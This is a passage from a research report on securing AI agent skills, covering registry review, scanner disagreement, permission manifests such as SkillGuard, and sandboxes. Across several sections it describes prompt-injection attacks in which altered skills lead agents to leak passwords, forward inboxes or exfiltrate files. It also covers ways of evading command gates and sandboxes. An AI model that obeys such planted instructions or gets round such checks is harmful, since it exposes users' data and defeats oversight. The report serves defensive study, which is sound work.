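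| Type of app | Submitted | Eventually approved |
| - | - | - |
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google Assistant, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google Assistant, for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon approved 193 of the 234 Alexa skills on the first attempt. It rejected the other 41, mostly over privacy, but approved them after the researchers made the violations less likely to appear during a short test.

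Alexa developers also filled in a compliance form, which asked, for example, whether the skill collected personal information. Amazon rejected skills whose developers reported a violation on the form and usually approved the rest. One children's skill asked for the child's full name, although its developer had answered that it collected no personal information. Amazon's reviewers, who may have been people or software, entered full names while testing the skill and approved it anyway. A review like this gives developers a reason to lie, because it mainly stops those who admit violations.

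Both companies sometimes gave different decisions on identical submissions. One account submitted 20 skills to Amazon within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule, and Amazon approved them all on the same day.

Amazon's reviewers could only test an Alexa skill by talking to it, because its code runs on a server they couldn't access. Skill registries don't have this limitation. Cheng and colleagues observed that Amazon's reviewers usually tried fewer than three responses. Many of the violations also concerned content, such as hate speech, so they are weak evidence of how well a review would detect password theft. Amazon told the researchers that it had since added more checks.

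#### Warning developers about unusual permissions

Google has also tried to reduce unnecessary access without deciding whether an app is malicious. In August 2017, it began warning Android developers whose apps requested permissions that similar apps didn't. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic et al., 2019) describes how the warnings worked.

1. Software found between 150 and 200 similar apps for nearly every app. It used their names, categories and descriptions, along with data on which apps people looked at together. Gmail's closest match was another email app, while a chess app was much further away.
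2. If fewer than 1% of the similar apps requested a certain permission, the developer saw a warning in a report on the app's test results. Google later raised the threshold to 3%.
3. The developer could remove the permission, explain it to users, or ignore the warning.

By February 2019, Google had warned the developers of 19,215 apps. The researchers compared these with two groups of apps whose developers had received no warning:

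| Group | Apps that removed a permission | Average number removed per app |
| - | - | - |
| Warned | 59% | 2.7 |
| Had unusual permissions, but no warning | 45% | 1.7 |
| Had no unusual permissions | 9% | 0.3 |

The 59% overstates the warnings' effect, since 45% of similar apps dropped a permission without a warning. The difference of about 14 percentage points is a better estimate. Even that is uncertain, because Google didn't choose at random which developers to warn. Developers in the middle group didn't receive the test report, so they may have worked differently in other ways.

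Developers removed only 20% of the permissions that Google had warned them about. The rate was 65% for a permission to see the accounts on a phone, but 7% for the camera. Most of the permissions they removed were ones the warnings hadn't mentioned. Peddinti and colleagues suggest that the warnings led developers to reconsider all the permissions they requested.

A mistaken warning does little harm, because the developer can ignore it. But the method can't detect unnecessary access that is common among similar apps. If most flashlight apps request the user's location, another that does will look normal.

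A registry could send similar warnings to skill authors. Most skills don't have an `allowed-tools` list to compare, so the registry could compare what the packages do instead. For example, it might tell the author of a note-taking skill that almost no similar skill reads credentials.

### How registries review skills now

ClawHub describes the most detailed process. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Erichsen and colleagues report that three kinds of scanner examine a submitted skill. A language model then uses the scanners' results, information about the skill's origin and any earlier moderation to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub also produces a *Skill Card* that documents the skill. A further step, signing the skill, is only a proposal.

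Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, say ClawHub reviews skills before publication. Pandey and colleagues read ClawHub's public documentation later in the year and found no mandatory review before publication. The process doesn't seem to keep out every skill it judges malicious, because 206 public skills in a May 2026 snapshot of ClawHub's data had that label. Some may have received the label after publication, since one of the scanners can return its results late.

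According to its documentation, Skillsmp scans skills automatically when someone installs them. Pandey and colleagues didn't test this. Scanning at installation could catch changes made since a skill was listed, but its author might not hear about a mistake until people are already using it.

Curated collections can be stricter. NVIDIA says its verified skills have been scanned, reviewed, signed and documented in a skill card. But not all curated collections are checked this thoroughly. Kapner reported that Claude Code's plugin marketplace had no central vetting.

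#### Disclosure in ClawHub's verdicts

ClawHub's review catches some incomplete declarations. One skill, by a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls Roku television devices. Its author hadn't properly disclosed that it also accepts commands through Telegram without clear access control. ClawHub labeled it suspicious, meaning users should review it before trusting it. Koc and colleagues consider the skill genuine and attribute the label to poor disclosure.

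Another skill copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the login token from an app the user already has open. One scanner gave it the highest possible risk score, but ClawHub labeled it clean because the skill was open about what it did. But ClawHub labeled an accurately described browser tool malicious because the tool advertised ways to get past websites' bot detection.

User reviews add little. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, examined all 65,175 ClawHub listings visible on 22 June 2026 and found that 78% had neither a star nor a comment. Most skills therefore have no visible warnings of the kind that Felt and colleagues hoped a few attentive Android users would give everyone else.

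### Three scanners that rarely agree

Koc and colleagues compared the results of ClawHub's three scanners for the latest versions of 67,453 skills.

| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged |
| - | - | - |
| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 5,225 (7.7%) |
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords | 4,434 (6.6%) |
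| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | 32,856 (48.7%) |

All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, or 0.69% of the total. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82% were flagged by only one.

The researchers found the most overlap between static analysis and SkillSpector. Of the 33,779 skills that at least one of these scanners flagged, both flagged 3,511 (10.4%).

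The overlap between SkillSpector and static analysis is low largely because SkillSpector flagged over seven times as many skills. It flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis did, but even if it had flagged all of them, the overlap would have been only 13.5%. The 6.5% overlap between VirusTotal and static analysis is a better measure of disagreement, because those two flagged similar numbers of skills.

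Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners specialize. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub labeled malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. SkillSpector had no result for the other 192, so its low count doesn't show that it is bad at finding malware. The labels also can't independently test the scanners, because the model that assigned them was given the scanners' results.

Xiong and Zhang found similar disagreement three weeks later when they compared a language-model scanner, static analysis and VirusTotal on 61,990 skills. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 skills, and all three flagged 446. This only weakly confirms the earlier result, because both studies examined largely the same skills in the same registry and used at least two of the same scanners.

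### Why disagreement is not an error rate

If all three scanners tested for the same yes-or-no property, at least one would be wrong whenever they disagreed. They disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills, so at least that many of their 185,970 results would be wrong, an error rate of about 13% or more.

Scanners can disagree without either being wrong, because they check for different things. VirusTotal can correctly find no known malware in the Roku skill's files while another scanner correctly reports that the skill hides a way to control it. Scanners can also agree and all be wrong, and counting disagreements would miss those errors.

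Measuring the scanners' errors requires a separate judgment of each skill. Xiong and Zhang had two people with experience in software security label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The labelers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should review, so a flagged skill wasn't necessarily malicious. Xiong and Zhang then weighted the results to represent the 276 skills they had sampled from.

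| Scanner | Flags that people agreed with | Concerning skills it found | Acceptable skills it didn't flag |
| - | - | - | - |
| Language model | 67% | 61% | 81% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 85% |

People still had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. A registry that approved every skill that all three scanners passed would therefore have approved many that needed a closer look.

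The percentages may be different for the whole registry, because the researchers used only skills whose latest version matched an archive from March. They did this to be sure that people and scanners had judged the same files. Many of the concerns had nothing to do with malware, so VirusTotal's low scores don't mean that it is poor at detecting malware.

### False alarms when malice is rare

Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 0.3% of them are malicious, the same share that ClawHub labeled malicious. Suppose also that a detector finds 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags only 2% of the harmless ones, which would make it much better than any scanner in the audit.

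- Of the 300 malicious skills, it flags 285.
- Of the 99,700 harmless skills, it flags 1,994.
- In total it flags 2,279 skills, of which 12.5% are malicious.

Seven of every eight skills the registry flags are therefore not malicious. If each check took a person 15 minutes, reviewing every flagged skill would take 570 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work. The registry would still miss 15 malicious skills.

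The same detector does much better where malice is more common:

| Share that is malicious | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Chance that a flagged skill is malicious |
| - | - | - | - |
| 0.16%, as Liu and colleagues confirmed in two registries | 152 | 1,997 | 7% |
| 0.3%, as in ClawHub's labels | 285 | 1,994 | 12.5% |
| 10%, as in submissions to the Chrome Web Store | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |

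The Chrome figure covers submissions, while the other two cover skills already public. A registry that checks submissions might therefore find a larger malicious share than was found in these public listings. Attackers can also adapt malicious skills to evade scanners, so a scanner's success rate in a test may not last.

Inaccurate declarations are so common that flagging them would do little to identify malicious authors. Pandey and colleagues found that 78% of tool lists didn't match their packages. If the same detector checked 1,000 such lists for mismatches, it would correctly flag 741 and wrongly flag about four, but few of the flagged lists would come from malicious authors.

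A registry therefore has good reason to handle inaccurate declarations separately from suspected attacks. It could automatically ask authors to correct their declarations, much as Google warned Android developers, and reserve its human reviewers for those attacks. A mismatch can help identify malicious skills, as it did for Wu and colleagues' detector, but on its own it is very weak evidence of malice.

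### A profile written by the reviewer

Pandey and colleagues suggest that registries or independent assessors examine each skill's package and write their own profile of what the skill can do, instead of relying on the skill author's account. The profile would give the evidence for each capability and note any uncertainty. For report-upload, it would list the shell command, the file access, the token and the upload, and point to the instruction or script behind each. It would also list what a reviewer should check next: how sensitive the report is, what the token permits, and whether the user has authorized the destination.

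The assessor would then digitally sign the profile for one version of the skill. Anyone could verify who issued it and which files it described. If the author changed the script, the profile would no longer apply.

#### What it would fix

This would solve several problems with author-written declarations. Authors who had never heard of `allowed-tools` would still get a profile, and the profile could cover credentials, which the standard has no field for. Authors also couldn't pass review just by giving the right answers on a form, as Alexa developers could.

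A registry could use the profiles to decide which skills people should read first. In Pandey and colleagues' sample of 6,309 listings, 397 could both read credentials and send data over the network, which they consider few enough to review by hand. But if the share were the same across ClawHub's 65,175 listings, there would be about 4,100.

#### What it couldn't see

A signature proves who made a statement, not that the statement is true. The assessor can miss a capability when reading the files, and a test run covers only some of what a skill can do. Pandey and colleagues counted the listings in which each method found a risk. Both methods flagged 978 listings, while another 1,653 were flagged only by reading and another 708 only by running the skill. Some of those 708 may reflect the testing agent's own behavior, but a profile based only on reading would probably miss some real risks.

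Assessors might also disagree about the same files. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, the system gave the same verdict on whether the skill was malicious for only 84% of them. Most of the verdicts that changed were for listings that already looked suspicious. The researchers didn't measure whether the list of capabilities stayed the same, so it could be more or less consistent than the verdicts.

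A profile also wouldn't cover changes outside the package, such as a new release of a dependency or an edited web page. It couldn't show whether a user who runs report-upload next month will want the report sent. A user who sees "signed" beside a skill might still take it to mean "safe".

Pandey and colleagues haven't built or tested such a system, so whether profiles would help users make better decisions is still an open question.

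### Who pays for appeals and repeat reviews?

Any review that can block a skill or damage its reputation needs a way to correct mistakes. When people checked skills that had passed the scanner Pandey and colleagues used, they raised two plausible concerns that turned out to be wrong. One was that a skill identified the user's device, but the suspected identifier was only a random number created on the computer. The other was that a script gave itself administrator access, but it already had those privileges.

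In the researchers' system, a more serious verdict usually takes effect automatically, while a less serious one has to wait for a person. This is sensible if the main worry is missing an attack, but an author whose skill the scanner has wrongly flagged has to wait for a correction, which can take longer than the flagging did.

Registry review would also take a lot of work. Xiong and Zhang found 26,229 ClawHub listings created in March 2026 that were still visible in June. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 41 people a month. That doesn't include updates, and 41% of all listings had more than one version. If every update needs a new signed profile, a popular skill with frequent updates could take far more time to review than an abandoned one.

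A registry could reduce the amount of human review by having software profile each new version and sending it to a reviewer only when its capabilities change. Chrome has a similar rule for updates that trigger a new permission warning. The profile would also have to include where data is sent, because otherwise the registry would miss an update that uses the same capabilities to send data to a different server.

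Reviewers could also save time by comparing submissions with earlier ones. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) used similarity between extensions to assess Google's vetting. Koc and colleagues cite research showing that many rule-breaking extensions closely resembled ones that a store had already vetted.

The proposal leaves open who would pay for the rest. If authors paid, people who publish free skills might stop maintaining them, or delay a security fix to avoid paying for another review. If the registry paid, it would have a reason to keep reviews brief, particularly if it benefits from having more listings. Security companies might review skills for free to attract customers, but they gain publicity from finding threats and would have less reason to spend money on appeals.

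Employers might pay to review the skills their staff use, and could share the results. Reviewing only the most downloaded 10% of ClawHub listings would cost less than reviewing them all and would cover 47% of downloads. Users of the other skills would have to rely on automated scans and what the author declared.

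## When does a declaration contain a skill?

A declaration contains a skill only if software that the skill can't alter blocks any access the declaration doesn't list. Android does this for the camera and contacts. For skills, a research system called SkillGuard cut successful attacks by nearly half in its tests. The attacks that still succeeded typically used access that the skill had declared for its ordinary work.

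### Four conditions

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the model inside an agent to an untrusted computer user. Someone can trick a user into running a harmful program, and a good operating system limits the damage anyway. An agent's software should do the same when hostile text has misled the model. A declaration can support this kind of protection if four conditions hold:

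1. Every action that matters goes through a check that the skill can't change or avoid.
2. The declaration can express what matters, such as which folder a skill reads and where it sends data.
3. The software can trace each action to the skill that caused it.
4. The software refuses any access that the declaration leaves out.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the first and last in 1975 as the computer security principles of *complete mediation* and *fail-safe defaults*. Android meets the third by running each app under its own user identity. Claude Code's `allowed-tools` field fails the fourth, because it only pre-approves tools.

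A skill can sometimes get around a check without changing it. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a skill that changes `PATH`, the list of folders where a computer looks for programs. The agent requests a trusted tool by name, the request passes the check, and the computer runs the skill author's replacement.

### Why shell access defeats a narrow tool list

Leaving other tools off a list achieves very little if the list includes the shell. Suppose an agent enforced a tool list containing only `Read` and `Bash`. The list has no tool for writing files or using the web, but a skill could still use the shell to edit files with `sed` and send data to a server with `curl`.

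A narrower shell entry helps only if the check can recognize what a command does. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, tested this on their own product, a gate that sorts commands by their text. They rewrote dangerous commands in 59 ways that didn't change the effect. The gate recognized every command wrapped inside another shell command. It recognized none of the three that downloaded a program in one step and ran it in a later one, because no single step looked dangerous. To catch these, the gate would need to track earlier commands. Averaged over eight rewriting techniques, it recognized 52%, but this figure is rough because some techniques had only three test cases.

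A declaration that listed exact commands would be stricter but would break most tasks. Taneja and Weber had an agent follow the documentation of 39 skills in an isolated container. Of the 144 commands it ran, only two appeared word for word in the documentation. The agent added options, combined steps and checked whether programs were already installed, much as a person would.

### Which skill caused the action?

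In Claude Code, a skill's instructions stay in the conversation after the task is finished. According to Anthropic, if the conversation grows too long, Claude Code summarizes it and then restores up to 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill. A skill the user called in the morning can therefore still influence a command in the afternoon, as can the user's requests, other skills and any web pages the agent has read. The model produces the command from all of this text, and the command has no label showing which sentence led to it.

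Suppose the report-upload skill is allowed to send data and a note-taking skill is not. The note-taking skill tells the agent to "back up finished documents", and the agent later sends a document to a server. If the software pools the permissions of all loaded skills, the note-taking skill gains network access. If it allows only what every loaded skill has declared, report-upload stops working whenever the note-taking skill is also loaded.

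Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context. They suggest running each skill in a fresh context with its own permissions. Claude Code can run a skill in a separate subagent if the skill's header specifies it, which would give the software a clear boundary for tracing. But the subagent's answer returns to the main conversation and could also contain instructions.

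### Harmful text in harmless requests

In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user's request is harmless but the files around the task contain the danger. They built 155 cases from 47 ordinary tasks by altering skill instructions and supporting files such as scripts, notes and stored memories. A separate program checked each run for evidence of the intended harm.

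In one case, the user asked for a web page charting stock prices. The altered skill described a file of login details as information to hand over with the page. The agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, put the username and password in a hidden part of the page, where anyone who received the page could find them.

Attacks succeeded in 15.5% of cases against Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and in 50.3% against Codex with GLM-5.1. The other seven combinations of agent and model fell in between. These rates don't predict how often ordinary skills cause harm, because the researchers designed every case as an attack and often altered more than a skill's own folder. Even when an agent fully completed the user's task, it also carried out the attack in between 24% and 54% of those runs.

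The success rate of attacks depended on the harness as well as the model. Attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded 50.3% of the time in Codex and 33.5% in Claude Code, while MiniMax-M2.7 was about equally vulnerable in both.

Jin and colleagues used a model to label the main weakness in 136 successful attacks from three of the combinations. The label was the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in 94 attacks (69%) and overly broad permissions in only 11 (8%). The labels are a model's judgment, but they fit the stock chart example. The agent was supposed to write a web page, and a permission to write files would have covered that page with or without the password in it.

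Two defenses, which the researchers tried on 60 of the cases, also fit this explanation:

| Defense | Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks fully completed |
| - | - | - | - |
| Written safety instructions | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 25 → 18 | 20 → 15 |
| Deny rules, hooks and scanning | Claude Code with GLM-5.1 | 19 → 20 | 20 → 17 |

The deny rules and hooks blocked eight tool calls across six cases. Four of those six attacks succeeded anyway, because the harm didn't depend on the blocked call. The written instructions helped more, but they don't contain the skill, since the model can ignore them. With the instructions, the agent also completed a quarter fewer tasks.

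### SkillGuard

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a permission system modeled partly on Android's. The system runs through an agent's hooks, so it works with several existing agents.

1. **Manifest.** A file in the skill's folder lists the permissions it needs, such as reading files or posting data to the web. Each entry tells SkillGuard to allow the action, ask the user or deny it. An entry can also carry conditions, for example that the skill may only use files in the current project.
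2. **Session policy.** SkillGuard starts each session with a set of default permissions. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the permissions in its manifest.
3. **Check.** Before each tool call, SkillGuard translates the tool's name into one of its own permissions and looks for a matching entry in the session policy.
4. **User's decision.** If an entry requires confirmation, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or refuse. An approval for the session keeps the entry's original conditions.
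5. **Shell analysis.** If the policy allows a shell command, a second model reads the command and any scripts it refers to, then lists the other permissions they need. SkillGuard checks those as well. If the analysis fails, it blocks the command.

The last step addresses the problem with shell access. In one test, an attacker added to a Word document skill an instruction to run `file_backup.py`, a script that sends the user's document to an outside server. The skill's manifest allowed file access but not posting to the web. SkillGuard's analysis found the web request inside the script and blocked it.

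SkillGuard also requires permission to load outside content into the agent's context. This permission controls whether the model can read the content, but not what the model does after reading it.

#### Does it meet the four conditions?

The vocabulary is broad. For example, "post to the web" covers every server in the world. Pan and colleagues read 1,260 skills from SkillsMP and noted each kind of resource that the agent was instructed to use. Their existing list of categories covered 1,407 of the 1,408 mentions, which shows that the categories are complete, but not that they are narrow enough to contain a skill.

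SkillGuard records which skill each permission came from, but it checks an action against the policy for the whole session, so a skill could probably use a permission that another loaded skill had declared.

The paper describes SkillGuard as asking the user about undeclared access in one passage and as blocking it in another. The difference matters because users tend to approve such requests. In the tests, SkillGuard blocked undeclared access, and the researchers automatically approved every declared request.

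#### Results and costs

Pan and colleagues ran 50 test cases on each of three agents. Each case had two versions, one in which the harmful instruction blended in with the skill's normal text and one in which it was obvious.

| Agent | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User's task completed |
| - | - | - | - |
| Gemini CLI | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
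| Codex | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

Codex accounted for much of the benefit and all of the drop in completed tasks. The researchers think some manifests left out permissions the agent needed for legitimate steps. They measured task completion only with the blended attacks present, so the drop could be larger or smaller for someone running clean skills.

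SkillGuard used 24.7% more tokens on average. Codex took nearly twice as long, partly because it tended to make a new plan after each refusal. Claude Code became 43% faster, since it often stopped when SkillGuard blocked something.

The manifests gave SkillGuard an advantage it wouldn't have in a public registry. Two of the researchers wrote them by hand from the safe version of each skill, before the attack was added. The experiment therefore shows what enforcement can do with an accurate declaration from someone trustworthy. An attacker who writes both the skill and its manifest can declare permission to post to the web.

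Two kinds of attack got through even when the manifests were accurate. In the first, the skill misused a permission it needed. An email skill contained an instruction to forward every message in the user's inbox to an outside address, and its manifest allowed sending email. In the second, the harm was in the content. A document skill contained an instruction to replace politically sensitive words, which takes the same permissions as any other edit.

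Pan and colleagues call their results a lower bound because a real user could have refused some of the requests, though a tired user might refuse very few. They also recommend limiting network permissions to particular servers. That could stop the email skill from contacting an unknown service, but the skill could still send the inbox to the wrong person through a permitted one.

### Sandboxes and network limits

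An operating system can restrict a program while it runs, whatever command started it. Claude Code has a sandbox that does this, but Anthropic says it is off by default and covers only shell commands and the programs they start. MCP servers, hooks, and Claude's own file and web tools run outside it.

With the sandbox on, a command can write to the current project and a temporary folder, but it can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the user blocks them. It can connect to servers only through a proxy, a separate program that checks each server's name against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, and in the default mode the user gets a prompt the first time a command needs a new server.

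File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network. Claude Code's sandbox therefore also prevents commands from editing the agent's own settings, skills and hooks, so that the programs it restricts can't tamper with it.

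If a command fails inside the sandbox, however, Claude can retry it outside. In the default mode the user has to approve the retry, but a matching allow rule such as `Bash(curl *)` approves it without a prompt. If a skill's pre-approvals count as allow rules here too, an author could add an entry to `allowed-tools` that lets a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Users can turn off these retries. They can also require Claude Code to stop if the sandbox can't start, since by default it runs commands without one.

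Under strict settings, many database programs and plain `ssh` can't connect, even to an allowed server, because they don't use the proxy. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work and describes running it inside a container or virtual machine, which also encloses the agent's other tools.

IronClaw, a security-focused alternative to OpenClaw, restricts tools more directly. Pirch and colleagues describe four broad permissions, including reading workspace files and calling other tools, and a list of allowed web addresses. IronClaw runs every tool in a sandbox except those from MCP servers.

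| Control | What it restricts | Can it give each skill different limits? | Main gap |
| - | - | - | - |
| Deny rules in Claude Code | Tool calls that match a rule | No | A script can do the same thing without using the forbidden command |
| Claude Code's sandbox | Files and servers that shell commands can reach | No | Other tools run outside it |
| IronClaw's permissions | Files, web addresses and other tools | By tool rather than by skill | Tools from MCP servers run outside the sandbox |
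| SkillGuard | Any tool call, plus what it finds in scripts | Partly, since a session pools permissions | Misuse of declared access |

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four agents and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, and 11 worked on NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container. Seven worked on IronClaw, but another four didn't apply, partly because it has fewer features. Seven worked on Nanobot, which is designed to be small rather than especially secure, with its optional sandbox turned on.

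IronClaw's sandbox protected stored credentials and the agent's own code. But its list of allowed addresses covered only some routes to the network, so the agent could still fetch an arbitrary web page. NemoClaw, which filters all its network traffic in one place, was the only agent to block that attack. All four agents could be made to message a stranger.

Nothing yet connects these sandboxes to a skill's header. Agent Skills and OpenSandbox, Alibaba's platform for running AI-generated code in isolation, moved to the same new foundation on the same day. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced them as separate projects, one for giving agents know-how and one for running their code safely.

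### How phones and browsers leaked

Even when a platform enforces permissions, apps can get data they have no permission to read. In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (2019), Reardon and colleagues ran more than 88,000 Android apps and looked for ones that sent such data off the phone. Some apps inferred the phone's location from the identity of its Wi-Fi router, which they read from an unprotected system file. A photo app read the coordinates stored in the user's pictures. Other apps had permission to read the phone's serial number and saved it in shared storage, where apps without that permission read it.

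Skills could use shared files in the same way. A skill with permission to read private documents could leave a copy in the project folder, and a second skill with network access could send it, without either skill exceeding its declared permissions.

Chrome's early experience was more encouraging. *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) reviewed 100 extensions and found 70 security flaws in 40 of them. The extensions were benign, but an attacker might take them over. Chrome's isolation of extensions from websites mostly worked against direct attacks by malicious sites. It did much less against an attacker who controlled the user's network and could alter code that an extension loaded over an unencrypted connection.

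Carlini and colleagues calculated that two further rules, one against loading scripts over such connections and one against scripts embedded in an extension's pages, would prevent 47 of the 50 most serious flaws. Both rules restrict where an extension's code can come from, and neither is a permission. A similar rule might contain skills better than a longer permission list would, since many known attacks have relied on downloaded programs or instructions from a website.

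### Combining registry verdicts with checks on actions

Taneja and Weber argue that a registry can't settle whether an action is acceptable, because the answer depends on whose computer it is. Their example is an ordinary installer that downloads a script and runs it immediately. A small start-up might allow an agent to do this, while a bank might forbid it for every publisher, however trustworthy.

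They searched the 29,257 ClawHub skills that every scanner and the registry's own model had rated clean. The instructions in 705 of them included an action that many organizations forbid, nearly always downloading and running code. One publisher released 506 of these skills, each with the same installer line. The other 199 came from 134 publishers, so the practice is fairly common, but much less so than the total suggests. In a manual check of 100 flagged skills, 92 contained such an instruction, and none of the 92 showed signs of malice.

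Their company, Pheo, makes a gate that sorts each command into one of 33 kinds of action. It holds unfamiliar actions for approval and always stops the most serious kinds, including running downloaded code, reading credentials and deleting data. The researchers had an agent install 53 of the clean-rated skills. The agent attempted one of the serious actions while installing 23 of them, and the gate stopped it every time. This shows that the gate works on benign skills, but not that it would withstand an attacker, who could split a download into steps the gate doesn't recognize. An agent with shell access could also edit the settings that turn the gate on, so the gate doesn't fully meet the first condition.

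The gate interrupted the user 3.2 times per skill. Letting ordinary shell commands run unattended would reduce this to 0.5. To decide when that is safe, Taneja and Weber calculate how many approvals in a row, *N*, would rule out a failure rate of *ε* or higher with 95% confidence:

(1 − ε)^N = 0.05

Ten approvals in a row rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 in a row. The formula assumes that future actions will resemble past ones, but a skill's author can change its behavior after the 59th approval. It also counts each approval as evidence that the action was safe, which is optimistic if the user has stopped reading the prompts.

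The researchers propose feeding registry verdicts into the gate. If a registry has marked a skill as suspicious, the gate would hold all of the skill's actions, however good its record. They haven't tested this combination. It would need a way to trace actions to skills, because the gate keeps records by type of action and by resource, such as a code repository, not by skill.

### Report-upload under four regimes

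Suppose the author of report-upload has corrected its declaration, which now covers reading files, running the upload script, reading a token and sending data. How much protection that gives depends on what the agent's software does with it:

- **Prose only.** The author describes the access in the instructions. The agent asks the user before running the script, and the user approves.
- **Pre-approval.** The author lists the script under `allowed-tools`, and Claude Code runs it without asking. The sandbox is off.
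- **Enforced manifest.** A system like SkillGuard allows the declared kinds of access and refuses everything else.
- **Enforced manifest with limits.** The skill can read only the reports folder and contact only the reporting service.

| What the skill or agent does | Prose only | Pre-approval | Enforced manifest | With limits |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Uploads the report, as the user asked | Works | Works | Works | Works |
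| A new version of the script deletes the user's files | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A new version sends the report to a stranger's server | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| A new version sends private letters from another folder | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| A new version uploads the report to an attacker's account at the same service | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
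| The agent uploads the report when the user only wanted a summary | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Pre-approval blocks no more than a prose declaration does, and it removes the user's chance to refuse. The enforced manifest blocks only the kinds of access that the skill never declared. This skill has legitimate reasons to read files and send data, so an attacker who takes it over already has the two permissions that matter most for stealing data.

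Limits on folders and servers help much more. Claude Code's sandbox can also hide the token by giving the script a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token only in requests to servers the user has chosen. A stolen placeholder is useless, but an attacker who puts their own token in the script can still send the report to their own account, because the connection goes to an allowed server.

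Only a decision about the particular request could stop the unwanted upload in the last row. The software could ask the user before every upload, but the user would have to read the prompt. It could instead apply a condition like those SkillScope adds to a skill's instructions, but the model would have to follow the condition.

Each stricter regime also breaks more legitimate work. Under an enforced manifest, report-upload would have failed on first use with its original header, which would at least have alerted its author. Most skills have no tool list and most existing lists are incomplete, so an agent that refused all undeclared access would break most skills that need any access. Exempting skills without a list would give attackers a reason not to write one.

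Once skills failed because of missing declarations, their authors would have the same reason as Android developers to declare more than they need. The limits on folders and servers would make this harder to hide but need more upkeep. If the reporting service moved its uploads to a new address, or the user kept a report on an external drive, the skill would fail until someone changed the limits. The skill's author shouldn't be able to change them alone, because a malicious author would add their own server.
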